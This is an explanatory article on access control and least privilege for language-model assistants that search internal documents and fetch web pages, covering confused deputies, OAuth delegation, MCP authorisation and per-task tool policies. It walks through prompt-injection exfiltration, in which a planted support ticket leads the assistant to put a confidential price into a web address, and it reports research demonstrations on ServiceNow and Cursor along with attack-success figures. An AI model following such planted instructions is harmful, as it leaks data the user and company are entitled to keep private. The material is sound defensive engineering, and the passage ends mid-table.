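# Access control and least privilege for language-model tools that read internal documents and fetch web pages

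## What can go wrong when one assistant reads internal documents and fetches web pages?

Access control is the part of computer security that deals with who may read or change which information. Companies now have to apply it to language models because they connect the models to their own files. An assistant combines a language model, which only produces text, with software that carries out the actions specified in that text. It is usually called an agent when the model chooses its own steps. This section covers assistants that have both a private-data tool and a web-fetch tool. A private-data tool returns internal content, typically by searching the company's documents. A web-fetch tool requests a public web address and returns the page to the model.

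Suppose a company's assistant has two tools, `search_kb` for searching internal documents and `fetch_url` for fetching web pages. Ana in finance and Ben in support both use the assistant, but only Ana is allowed to read a memo about a planned acquisition. The knowledge base that `search_kb` searches holds the memo along with thousands of other documents, including support tickets written by customers. The assistant could repeat the memo's contents to Ben, or a customer's ticket could cause the assistant to send them to an address outside the company. In both cases, private data reaches someone with no right to it, which security engineers call exfiltration.

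### Tool calls and the context window

Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only emits a structured request, while other code performs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. When Ana asks what price the company offered, the software sends the model her question with a description of each tool and its arguments. The model might reply with a request to run `search_kb` with the query "acquisition offer price". Ordinary code runs the search, appends the result and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model answers instead of requesting another tool.

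The model's request always passes through ordinary code before it is executed, and that code can block it. The company writes the code behind `search_kb` and can add any check it likes. Anthropic, however, runs its own web-fetch tool on its own servers, and the fetched page normally reaches the model before the company's application sees any response. A company that uses such a tool cannot add its own check at that point and depends on the settings the vendor offers.

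The conversation is held in the context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* defines as all the text a model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself. Once `search_kb` returns the memo, the window contains the memo along with Ana's question, the company's standing instructions and any web page the assistant has fetched. The model can use any of this text when it writes the arguments of its next tool call, so any of it can end up in a web address.

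### How a search finds the memo

An assistant cannot read a whole knowledge base for every question, so it retrieves relevant passages. The software cuts each document into chunks, which are passages that it indexes and returns whole. In the file-search tool that OpenAI offers developers, a chunk is by default 800 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and overlaps its neighbour by 400. A second model, the embedding model, turns each chunk into a list of numbers, 256 of them by default in OpenAI's tool, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A vector index stores the lists.

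When a question arrives, the software embeds it too and compares it with the stored chunks. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the question's list q and the chunk's list c:

similarity(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ ‖c‖)

The similarity score is near 1 when the two lists point the same way and near 0 when they have little in common. The software places the k best matches, the "top k", in the context window. OpenAI's file search returns each chunk with its similarity score and source file. By default it adds at most 20 chunks, so one question can bring in up to 16,000 tokens from as many as 20 documents, even though the user may see only a two-line answer.

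The formula contains no term for permission. If Ben asks why the company has frozen hiring at one of its offices, and the acquisition memo holds the best explanation, the memo's chunk will score highest. The formula ranks a customer's ticket for inclusion in the context window in the same way.

### Authentication, authorisation and a compiler at Tymshare

Most of the vocabulary for Ben's case comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). To authenticate is to verify the identity of whoever makes a request. A principal is the entity that holds permissions and is accountable for their use. To authorise a principal is to grant it access to certain information. An access-control list names the principals who may use a given object. The memo's list includes Ana but not Ben. Ben can log in, but if the company checks his password and then lets the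 assistant search everything for him, it has authenticated him without checking what he may read.

The same paper set out the principle of least privilege, that every program and every user should work with only the access the job requires. For an ordinary application, the developer can decide this access in advance. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that an agent has no fixed job, because the user sets a new one with each request. Their example is an agent told to comment on one issue in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. Within the user's session, the agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, and its window already holds text that strangers may have written. Ana's question about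 the offer price requires only `search_kb`, so there is no reason to make `fetch_url` available. If she also asks how the offer compares with a rival's published accounts, the assistant needs both tools.

A program can also misuse access that it was rightly given. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on language features in a system directory, so the staff gave it a licence to write to files there. The same directory held the billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for his debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler held the licence, and the billing information was lost. Hardy insists that the output code was correct when Tymshare wrote it. It became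 wrong when the staff added the licence, and nobody could have noticed without examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence, and no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy prefers to use capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that both identify a file and carry the right to write to it. The user would pass the compiler a ticket for his output file, but could not pass one for the billing file because he would not have one.

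Ben's leak has the same structure. If `search_kb` logs in to the knowledge base with an account that may read everything, Ben's question runs with that account's permissions and the search returns the memo. Ben may only have been curious about the hiring freeze, without trying to get around any restriction. IDM's *Downstream AI Data Violations More Than Double* reports figures from the security vendor Netskope on how often this happens. Within a year, cases in which an AI service returned information that the user or agent had no right to see rose from an average of 12 per organisation per week to 31, and from 72 to 206 among the top quarter of organisations. These figures count the vendor's own alerts, so they depend on what its products flag. Employees sending sensitive data into AI applications still produced far more alerts, 8,752 in every 10,000, compared with 924 for AI services returning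 information they should not have.

### Why a model obeys text it should only read

Prompt injection is text in a model's input that the model follows as an instruction, although the text's author had no right to give one. Willison, the programmer who coined the term, distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to produce something its vendor forbids. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the vendor. Prompt injection harms the user or the user's employer.

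Willison took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, an attack in which a visitor types database code into a web form and the database executes it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the comparison is dangerous, as he wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection completely by passing the visitor's text separately, so the database never interprets it as code. A language model has no such separation. It receives a single sequence of tokens and predicts the next one, and any division between instructions and data comes only from training. David C would rather call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". He agrees with Willison about the cause, but he worries that engineers who remember how SQL injection was fixed will expect the same kind of fix for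 prompt injection, and he doubts that one will come.

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, turned the missing boundary into a quantity. Let g be a model that takes an instruction and some data, s a task, d the data for it, and x a short probe that reads like a task of its own. The separation score is

sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

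where D measures how much two distributions of outputs differ and E averages over many examples. If the model behaves the same whether the probe stands among the instructions or among the data, the score is zero. Outsiders cannot compute this for most models, so the group used a stand-in. One task asks for the sentiment of a paragraph about a product launch, and the paragraph ends with an unrelated question about the name for a group of crows. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the question when it should only have classified it. The practical score takes the cases where the telltale word appears with the probe among the instructions, and counts how often the word stays away when the probe moves to the data. Over 9,160 such examples no model achieved high separation. Careful prompting and fine-tuning either helped little or made the models less useful.

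Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since trained hard against the problem. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) describe what that training has and has not changed. Software tags each part of a conversation with its role, such as user or tool output, and models learn to follow commands in user text but treat tool output only as information. The researchers trained small classifiers on a model's internal activations, using identical text under different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the tag's effect inside the model. When the researchers put text written like a user's under the tool tag, the classifiers still assigned it a 76 to 88 percent probability of being user text across four models. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a file, the attack succeeded 2 percent of the time when the planted command scored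 lowest as user text and 70 percent when it scored highest.

The same paper also contains evidence on the other side. Most of the models it tested followed ordinary planted commands in only 0 to 2 percent of trials, which is a real improvement, though one small model followed them in 26 percent. But a different form of planted text raised the rate to between 56 and 70 percent on every model. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had memorised familiar attacks without learning to recognise where text comes from. They examined internal activations only in models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the mechanism may differ in the largest models.

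Users would not want an assistant to ignore every instruction it finds in a document, as Christodorescu and colleagues explain. An agent asked to summarise an issue may find that it depends on a second issue and sensibly read that too. A tool's documentation is itself a set of instructions from outside. Whether an instruction is a welcome adjustment or an attack depends on who wrote it and how far it changes the task, and current agents have poor information about who wrote it.

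### What a thief needs, and which tool supplies it

Willison lists three conditions which together let an attacker steal data through an assistant, and calls them the lethal trifecta. The assistant has access to private data; it reads untrusted content, meaning any text that someone outside the trusted group could have written; and it can communicate outward. The company's two tools meet all three, with one to spare:

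| Tool | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_kb` | Yes, the memo | Yes, customers' tickets | No |
| `fetch_url` | No | Yes, any public page | Yes, the request itself |

Fetching a web page, shown in the bottom row, meets two of the conditions, which surprises people because it feels like only reading. The first is met because the page comes from a stranger. The second is met because the assistant must send a request to a server that an outsider controls, and the address in that request can carry data. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request as a possible way for data to leave, and even a link that the user later clicks.

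The middle column matters when choosing a fix. If a company restricted `fetch_url` to pages it trusts, hostile text could still reach the assistant through the tickets in the index, because documents on an internal server can also be untrusted. If the company removed the tickets instead, hostile text could still arrive through web pages.

A customer can steal the offer price by submitting a ticket that contains text meant for the assistant. The company's software indexes the ticket with the rest. Some weeks later, Ana asks about the acquisition and about complaints from a customer that both firms share. `search_kb` returns chunks of the memo and the ticket, which also matches her question. The model treats the ticket's text as an instruction and requests `fetch_url` with an address that contains the offer price. The software runs the request, and the price appears in the customer's server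 log. Ana may see nothing odd in the answer.

An attacker can get hostile text into a knowledge base without having an account. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) lists support tickets as one of the legitimate channels through which such text enters, and notes that a defence that inspects only the user's message will miss it. One such document can affect every user whose question retrieves it, and its instructions may be invisible to a human reviewer.

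Researchers have shown this on real products. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* reports a test by Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni on ServiceNow, a platform that many companies use for support. An agent that only had to categorise a ticket followed instructions in the ticket's text and enlisted other agents that could read customer records and send email. ServiceNow replied that the system was working as designed. It then updated its documentation and warned customers, but left the feature on by default. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a second case, in which a ticket in the project tracker Jira led the code editor Cursor to leak secrets from a developer's machine. The attack worked only if the developer had switched off confirmation prompts. Both were demonstrations by researchers, so they show that such attacks are possible, but not how often criminals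 use them.

### Two leaks, two controls

A company can stop the leak to Ben by checking each retrieved chunk against his access rights before the model sees it. If the memo never enters the context window, no wording of Ben's question can extract it, and the check is ordinary code that gives the same result every time. This check does not stop the ticket when Ana asks. She is allowed to read the memo, so `search_kb` is right to return it to her, and the price leaves the company without violating any access-control list.

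Saltzer and Schroeder used a separate term, confinement, for the protection missing there. It means letting a program that someone else wrote work on data while ensuring that it cannot pass the data on. For the assistant, that means limiting egress, which is any request that leaves the controlled network, whatever its purpose. An egress limit would not prevent Ben's leak, because Ben reads the answer inside the company and no data has to leave the network.

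David C relays a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing text from some party should drop to that party's privileges. Applied strictly, the rule would take away the assistant's access to both the memo and `fetch_url` as soon as a customer's ticket entered the context window, and Ana could no longer ask about the acquisition and the complaints together. Few companies will accept that for every question. Checking each user's rights does at least limit what an attacker can steal. When Ben's question retrieves the hostile ticket, the customer who wrote it can obtain only what Ben may read, though for a support worker that may still include every other customer's tickets.

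## Whose authority should a tool call carry?

To check Ben's rights, the search service must first identify him as the user behind the request. The request comes from the assistant's software, so the service can identify him only from the credential sent with it. That credential could belong to the assistant alone, represent Ben, or name both. The choice determines how much a hijacked assistant (one whose model has followed a prompt injection) can read, what the audit log shows, and whether the assistant can work when no user is logged in.

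### One account that reads everything

A service account is a login that belongs to a program instead of a person. Suppose an administrator creates one called `kb-reader`, lets it read the whole knowledge base of 60,000 documents, and stores its key in the assistant's settings. Every search then runs with that key, which is how Ben's question about the hiring freeze brings up the acquisition memo.

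The company can improve on this by sending Ben's name with each query and filtering the results by it. The key still opens all 60,000 documents, though, so the filter has to work in every piece of code that uses the key. Wherever a developer forgets the filter, a hijacked assistant can read all of them.

The log doesn't help much either, because it records that `kb-reader` opened the memo no matter who asked. To find Ben, an investigator has to match the time against the assistant's own conversation records. Scheduled tasks are easy, though, because the account works at any hour.

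### Borrowing Ana's rights

The assistant could instead log in as the user. Giving it Ana's password would be a poor way to do this, because the assistant could then open everything she can until she changes the password. OAuth, the usual standard for lending an application limited access, replaces the password with an access token. The assistant's software sends Ana's browser to an authorisation server, here the company's login system. She logs in and approves the request, and the server issues a token. The software attaches the token to each search, so the model never needs to see it.

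A token carries one or more scopes, short strings that specify what kind of access it allows. With the scope `kb:read`, the assistant can search the knowledge base but cannot edit it. The scope does not list documents, so the search service still has to look up which ones Ana may read.

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, and a short lifetime limits the damage if a thief copies one. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin et al., RFC 8693) includes an example token that expires after 60 seconds and another that lasts an hour.

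The assistant now uses Ben's access rights to answer his question, so the memo stays out of the answer. If Ana may read 40,000 documents, a hijacked assistant working for her can read all of them but no others. But the log may record only that Ana opened the memo, so nobody can tell whether she or the assistant did it. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation, meaning that the service cannot distinguish the assistant from Ana within the rights that the token grants.

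Scheduled tasks are harder to run with a user's access token. If Ana wants a digest of customer complaints every Monday at six, her token will have expired by then. The software can keep a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it exchanges for new access tokens. Jones and colleagues allow for one when a program must work without the user present. The company then stores a credential that lets the software act as Ana in her absence, and must cancel it if she leaves the company.

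### Naming both Ana and the assistant

Under what Jones and colleagues call delegation, the assistant keeps an identity of its own and the token records that it acts for Ana. The software sends the authorisation server two tokens, a subject token that stands for Ana and an actor token that stands for the assistant. The server checks both. Ana's token may also contain a `may_act` entry naming the programs that can act for her, which the server can consult before it agrees. It then issues a new token with contents like these:

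```
{
  "sub":   "ana",
  "act":   { "sub": "assistant" },
  "aud":   "knowledge-base",
  "scope": "kb:read",
  "exp":   1791374460
}
```

The `sub` entry is the person whose rights are in use, `act` is the program using them, `aud` is the service that should accept the token, and `exp` is when the token expires. The log can now record that the assistant opened the memo for Ana, rather than Ana opening it herself. The search service can also apply both Ana's rights and the assistant's. If the company has registered the assistant for only 12,000 of Ana's 40,000 documents, a hijacked assistant can read only those 12,000.

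Two details of the standard can weaken this. The exchange does not tie the new token to the old one, so cancelling Ana's original token does not by itself cancel the tokens the software obtained with it. And when one agent hands work to another, the token can list the whole chain of actors, but the receiving service must base its decision only on the user and the current actor. A tightly restricted assistant that passes Ana's request to a helper with wider rights may therefore obtain more than it could read itself, unless the authorisation server refuses the exchange. In the ServiceNow test, a ticket-sorting agent likewise enlisted more capable agents.

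Products do not yet record the actor uniformly. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, writes that existing standards supply the parts but no consistent way to combine them across token types. The document is one author's proposal, so a company that buys assistants from two vendors may have to reconcile two kinds of log for some time.

When nobody is logged in, there is no subject token, so the assistant can act only as itself. Microsoft recommends using an agent's own identity for scheduled tasks and monitoring, and an on-behalf-of flow, which exchanges a user's token, for work done for a user. Vasilevitzky and Elkabas, writing for the security firm Semperis, decoded a token from an agent running on its own identity. The token identified the agent instead of a user and included permission to read the profile of every user in the organisation. An agent identity with such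 broad permissions is effectively a service account. Microsoft blocks agents from a set of high-risk permissions, but the company still has to decide carefully which of the others to grant. For the Monday digest, it could let the assistant's identity read only complaint tickets, and send the result only to people who are allowed to read those tickets themselves.

Giving agents separate identities does little to limit the damage from stolen credentials unless the agents also have separate credentials. In Microsoft's system, each agent has its own identity and permissions, but its login credentials belong to a shared template called a blueprint. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) warns that a thief who obtains a blueprint's credentials may gain control of every agent created from it.

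### A token for one service only

Suppose Ana's token worked at both the knowledge base and the payroll system. Whoever controlled the knowledge-base server could take the token from an incoming search and present it to the payroll system. *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (RFC 8707), by Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, prevents this with a `resource` parameter, in which the software states where it intends to use the token. The authorisation server writes that destination into the token's `aud` entry, and any other service that checks the entry will reject the token.

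Scopes usually limit what software may do, not where it may do it. A token requested with several scopes and several destinations allows every scope at every destination. For example, an assistant that needs to read the knowledge base and write to Ana's calendar might request one token with `read` and `write` for both services. That token would also let it alter the knowledge base and read the calendar. Requesting two tokens, each with one scope and one destination, avoids the problem. `fetch_url` should carry no company token, because public pages don't require one and the server may belong to a stranger.

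### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is an open standard for connecting assistants to tools. A client inside the assistant sends tool calls to a server, which runs the tool. The latest version carries the date 28 July 2026, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes it as the fifth release, with stricter authorisation than before. If the company puts `search_kb` behind such a server, the exchange under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) runs as follows:

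1. The client calls the server without a token. The server refuses and should name the scope that the call requires, here `kb:read`.
2. The client finds the authorisation server that the search server trusts, and sends Ana there to log in and approve.
3. The client requests a token and must name the search server in the `resource` parameter.
4. The client repeats the call with the token in a header, never in the web address. The server must verify that the token was meant for it.

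If Ana later asks the assistant to correct a document, the server again rejects the request and specifies the additional scope required. The client should then request a new token covering both its earlier scopes and the new one, so that it keeps permissions it may still need. This spares Ana repeated approvals, but the scopes accumulate, so the token used for her next search also permits editing. A company that wants to remove the added permissions when a task ends has to arrange that itself.

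The starting scopes can also be too broad. If the server's first refusal does not specify a scope, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* defends this by arguing that a general-purpose client cannot determine which scopes it needs, while the user and the authorisation server can. This works only if the developer keeps the list short. The same guidance lists publishing every possible scope as a common mistake and notes that users abandon consent screens that ask for too much.

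Suppose the search server fetches its documents from a separate document store. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the search server from forwarding Ana's token to the store. The server must use a separate token issued by the store's own authorisation server. Forwarding Ana's token would let callers bypass limits that depend on the token's intended recipient, and the store's log could attribute requests to the wrong program. A thief with a stolen token could also use the search server as a relay.

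Token exchange can produce the separate token while keeping Ana's name in it, but the ban on forwarding does not require developers to use it. The search server could check Ben's token carefully, then log in to the document store with an account that can read everything. This would comply with the ban, but Ben would get the memo unless the server filtered the results itself. A buyer should therefore ask whose rights apply at the last service in the chain, where the documents are.

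An MCP server that relays requests to an outside service can also become a confused deputy during login if it uses one fixed identity with that service for all its clients. Once Ana has approved that identity, the outside service may record her approval in a browser cookie. An attacker can then register a new client with the relay and get Ana to follow a link. Because of the cookie, the outside service skips its consent screen, and the attacker receives a code that gives access in her name. The Model Context Protocol requires such relays to get Ana's consent for each client before contacting the outside service, and to send codes only to the exact address that the client registered.

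Authorisation in MCP is optional, so all of this applies only where a developer has chosen to use it. Servers that communicate with the assistant through a local process are supposed to take their credentials from their environment, and those could include the key to `kb-reader`. The company therefore cannot determine whether Ben can read the memo just from a vendor's statement that its tool supports MCP.

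Companies also had a practical reason to avoid per-user tokens, because each employee had to approve each server. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026) describes a Model Context Protocol extension, declared stable in June, that lets a company grant access through its central login system instead. In Anthropic's version, the tool's authorisation server receives a signed statement of the user's identity, checks its issuer, intended recipient and expiry, and then returns an access token. Ana's tools work from her first login, and the security team decides which servers the assistant may use.

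### The intersection rule

An assistant should be able to read a document only if the user may read it, the company has cleared the assistant for it, and the present task needs it. If U, A and T are the sets of documents that meet each condition, then

effective access = U ∩ A ∩ T

In Ana's case, U contains 40,000 documents, and the company has registered the assistant for 12,000 of them. Answering her question about the acquisition and the shared customer's complaints requires 300 of those 12,000. The assistant should have access to only those 300, which is 0.5% of what `kb-reader` could open. If the company enforces U and A but not T, the assistant can open all 12,000.

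The assistant's registration must never add to what a user can read. The memo is in A because Ana needs it, but it is not in Ben's U, so it never appears in his results. If the system allowed a read when either the user or the assistant had permission, which is the union of U and A, Ben would get the memo.

OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for a setting that restricts ChatGPT's outside connections, describes a similar rule in a working product. In a company workspace, a member may be unable to use a connected app because nobody has assigned it to them, an administrator has not enabled the action, or they lack access to the underlying file. A Lockdown Mode role also blocks a capability even if another role grants it. Any one of these restrictions is enough to block an action, and access to an app never overrides the permissions in the system it connects to.

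The search service can work out U and A from the names in the token and its own access lists. T is harder to work out because `kb:read` is the same for every question Ana asks, so the limit for a particular task has to come from outside the token.

### Why the model must not say who is asking

A developer might give `search_kb` two arguments, `query` and `user`, and let the model fill in both. The model's output would then determine whose rights apply. If Ben claimed to be Ana, or if a ticket in the results named her, the model might write `user="ana"` and the service would return the memo. The model could also pick up the wrong name from a long conversation, without any attacker.

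The fix is to remove the argument. The application already knows who is logged in, so it attaches Ben's token to the call outside the text the model writes. The model still chooses the query, and it can even ask for a document by number, because the service checks that request against the rights in the token.

The same care applies to any identifier that stands in for a person. For example, an MCP server may save Ana's search and return an identifier that the model includes in later calls. The Model Context Protocol forbids servers from treating such an identifier as proof of the caller's identity. The server should store it with the user's name from the verified token and refuse it when anyone else presents it.

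Instructing the model to write only the true user's name would not be an adequate substitute for code that reads the name from a verified token. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a check which correctly refuses 99 percent of the time still lets attackers through the other 1 percent. If each attempt succeeded independently with that probability, someone who tried 100 times would get through at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Repeated attempts would not make the code more likely to accept a false name.

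### A hijacked assistant still has Ana's rights

Even if the company has done all of this correctly, the customer can still use the hostile ticket to steal the offer price when Ana asks about the acquisition and the complaints. The token is valid, names Ana and the assistant, and works only at the knowledge base. The memo is in U, A and T, since Ana asked about it, and `fetch_url` needs no token to send the price out.

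Short-lived tokens make no difference here. They limit how long a thief can use a copied token, but the hijacked model doesn't need to copy one. When it requests a tool call, the software attaches a fresh token, just as it would for a legitimate request. The log shows which documents the assistant opened for Ana, but that helps only after the price has leaked.

Christodorescu and colleagues sort eleven real attacks on agents by the security principles each one violated. They mark a prompt-injection attack on Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, as a failure of information flow and of reliance on the user, but not of least privilege. An outsider can misuse an agent's permissions even when those permissions aren't excessive.

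Giving the assistant access to fewer documents still limits the damage if it is hijacked. If a ticket hijacks the assistant while it is answering Ana's question, the assistant can reach 300 documents instead of 40,000. If the question is about holiday allowances, it should not be able to reach the memo.

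## How narrowly can a tool be scoped to one task?

A token's scope does not change with the question, so a company that wants to limit a search to what one question needs has to add a check between the model and its tools. Ordinary code compares each call the model requests with a set of written rules, called a policy, and either runs the call or refuses it. The code checks only the tool's name and arguments. The difficulty is that someone or something has to write a different policy for every user request.

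### Six ways to narrow a tool

A company can restrict:

- whether the model can call the tool at all;
- whether the tool may only read or may also write;
- which collections of documents it reaches;
- which values its other arguments can take;
- how many calls the model can make, and how many results each one returns;
- how long the permission lasts.

The company can apply the first restriction even to a tool that the vendor runs, such as Anthropic's web-fetch tool, by leaving it off the list of tools sent with Ben's question. The software must then refuse calls to any tool not on the list. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes a defence that hides tools and requires this refusal, because a model could otherwise still call a hidden tool by name.

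Removing whole tools is a coarse way to limit an agent. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) compares several defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, with hostile instructions planted in the data the agent reads. In one defence, a model chose tools for each task before the agent started, and the software hid the rest. The agent completed 71 percent of ordinary tasks, compared with 84 percent without the defence, and the planted instructions still succeeded 9 percent of the time. The filter sometimes removed tools that a task needed, and it did not limit how the agent used the remaining ones.

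Limits on arguments are finer, but they require a tool with suitable arguments. If `search_kb` accepts only a free-text query, the code cannot predict from "October refunds" which documents will come back. The company would have to add arguments for the collection, category and dates, and the search service would have to apply them as strict filters rather than ranking hints.

### A policy for October's refund tickets

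Suppose that in early November Ben asks the assistant to "summarise our refund tickets from October". A policy for this task could be as short as this:

```
task     "summarise our refund tickets from October"
expires  with the answer, or after 15 minutes

allow search_kb when
    collection  == "support-tickets"
    category    == "refund"
    from        >= 2026-10-01
    to          <= 2026-10-31
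    max_results <= 20
  for at most 10 calls

forbid fetch_url

refuse any call that no rule allows
```

The model first calls `search_kb` with the query "reasons for refund", the ticket collection, the refund category, the first and last days of October and a limit of 20 results. The code finds the rule for `search_kb`, checks the five conditions, counts this as the first of ten calls and passes the call on. The search service still checks Ben's own rights and returns 20 chunks.

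One chunk comes from a hostile ticket, and the model responds by requesting `fetch_url` with an address that contains other customers' names. A rule forbids `fetch_url`, so the code never sends the request and nothing reaches the attacker's server. The model receives an error instead of a page, and Ben still gets his summary. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy system whose default error message gives the reason for the refusal and repeats the user's task so that the agent can carry on with it.

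A hijacked assistant can now read only October's refund tickets instead of every ticket Ben may read. Text in a ticket could still lead the model to leave out a complaint or misstate a figure in its summary, because the code checks only tool calls, and writing an answer involves none. Shi and colleagues exclude such attacks from Progent's scope.

### Rules that an administrator fixes

A single fixed policy for all users is easy to review, but it has to suit every task. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) tested two fixed policies on an agent that handled files and email. The strict policy blocked every change, so the agent finished none of its 20 tasks, all of which involved writing something. The loose policy blocked only deletion, and the agent finished 12.2 tasks on average, but the policy did not stop it from forwarding messages when following instructions in a planted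 email.

Rules about kinds of tool need less tailoring than rules about tasks. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, a framework built on mandatory access control, in which central rules apply to every program no matter who runs it. Each tool has labels for what it acts on (local data, an external service or a physical device), whether it reads, writes or executes, and how sensitive the operation is. Two more labels show whether its results are private and whether they come from a trusted source.

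As the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph of which tools have returned results to the agent and which tools the agent calls next. Each rule describes a path through this graph and says whether to allow the call, deny it or ask the user. One published rule denies any write or execute operation of moderate or high sensitivity once unfiltered content from an external tool has reached the agent. This rule applies whether the task concerns refunds, acquisitions or holiday allowances, so nobody has to anticipate Ben's question.

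SEAgent resets the graph and clears the agent's context with each request. Resetting the graph prevents a web search in the morning from blocking an unrelated action in the afternoon. The context must be cleared too, because a hostile instruction from the morning could otherwise remain there without being covered by the rules. When the agent needs something from an earlier request, a memory component restores that entry and its links in the graph.

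SEAgent allows any call that matches no rule, whereas the refund policy blocks such calls. When SEAgent prompts the user, one of the answers creates a permanent exception that takes priority over the existing rules, so Ana could cancel a central restriction with one careless click.

### Rules that a model writes from the request

Tsai and Bagdasarian designed Conseca to avoid having to choose between overly strict and overly loose policies. A model writes a new policy for each request before the agent starts work. The model receives the request, the tools' documentation and trusted context that the developer selects. In the prototype, this context included file names and email addresses but no email contents. For each tool, the model specifies whether the agent may call it, what patterns the arguments must match, and why. Ordinary code then enforces the policy.

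For Ben's request, the trusted context could be the knowledge base's list of collections and categories, which is enough to write the policy above. The customer who wrote the hostile ticket cannot influence that policy because the model that writes it never reads tickets.

Progent starts in much the same way but lets the policy change as the agent learns more. Shi and colleagues give the example of an agent carrying out the to-do list in an email. At first it needs only the tools for finding that email, but the list includes posting a summary on Slack, a workplace messaging service, which requires other tools. After each tool call, and before seeing the result, a model decides whether the result might justify changing the policy. If so, it reads the result and proposes a new policy.

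Hostile text in the result could influence this proposal, so Progent checks it with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that a policy P allows. Progent adopts a new policy P′ automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that P′ allows nothing that P did not. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. If the model proposes reducing Ben's limit from 20 results to 10, the change takes effect at once. Adding the collection that holds the company's refund rules is an expansion, and so is adding `fetch_url`. The solver treats both alike, so the approver has to work out that the first serves Ben's task and the second serves the attacker. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results may lead Progent's updates to loosen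 its rules. The solver detects any loosening, but this helps only if the approver then refuses it.

Progent also accepts fixed rules from an administrator and applies them first. If these rules forbid a call, nothing the model writes can allow it. The company could therefore block every assistant from the payroll collection and let the model narrow access to everything else.

Zhang and colleagues' framework, AgentSandbox, limits the data an agent receives as well as its actions. A persistent agent keeps the user's long-term profile and has no direct contact with outside services. For each task, the software starts a temporary agent, which gets only the data that a data minimiser passes on. A firewall checks the format of everything the temporary agent exchanges with outside services, and a filter checks its answer. The software then discards the agent, along with any hostile instruction it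 has picked up. The rules on what data to share are prompts, which the system revises by weighing task success against privacy. A model following a prompt can make mistakes that a fixed comparison of arguments would not, which is one reason to make the firewall a separate layer with fixed rules.

### Tools released one step at a time

Ben's policy lets the assistant use `search_kb` until it has finished its answer. A plan can shorten that permission to a single step. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends that a planning model list all the steps before the agent reads any outside content. The software then supplies only the tool for the current step. If the plan is to add up some costs and email the total, the agent has a calculator during the first step but cannot send email. Hostile text that arrives during the calculation cannot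 add a step, but it can still corrupt the total, which the agent will then email as planned.

Iyer and Babu make the release of a tool depend on what the agent has already established. Their method, risk-aware causal gating, describes each tool by the facts it needs, the facts it produces and its level of risk. The software searches for the best sequence of tools from the current facts to the goal, adding up a score for each sequence:

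score = Σ cost + λ Σ risk

The software chooses the sequence of tools with the lowest score. Each tool adds 1 to the score, plus its risk (0, 1 or 4) multiplied by λ. At the default λ of 2, the risk from one high-risk tool adds as much as eight extra steps with no risk, so the software favors a long safe sequence over a short dangerous one. It then offers the model only the next tool in the sequence.

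A tool of medium or high risk also needs authorisation. The software reveals it only when all the facts that authorise it have been established, or α ⊆ s, where α is the set of authorising facts and s is the set of facts established so far. For example, an agent that has to reply to an email cannot see `send_email` until the fact "recipient confirmed" is established. Until then, the software offers a trusted tool that can confirm the recipient, or stops and asks for help if there is none. Tools that only pass on text from outsiders are not allowed to record authorising facts, because an attacker could otherwise forge them.

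The protection depends on how hard those facts are to establish. In Iyer and Babu's benchmark, reading an email is enough to mark its deletion as approved. The method also doesn't restrict the arguments of a revealed tool, so a hijacked model could misuse `send_email` as soon as it appears.

### What the tests measured

The table gives results before and after each defence. An asterisk marks superseded models, including Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the last row. Agent Security Bench and InjecAgent, like AgentDojo, test agents against planted instructions.

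| Framework | Tested on | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
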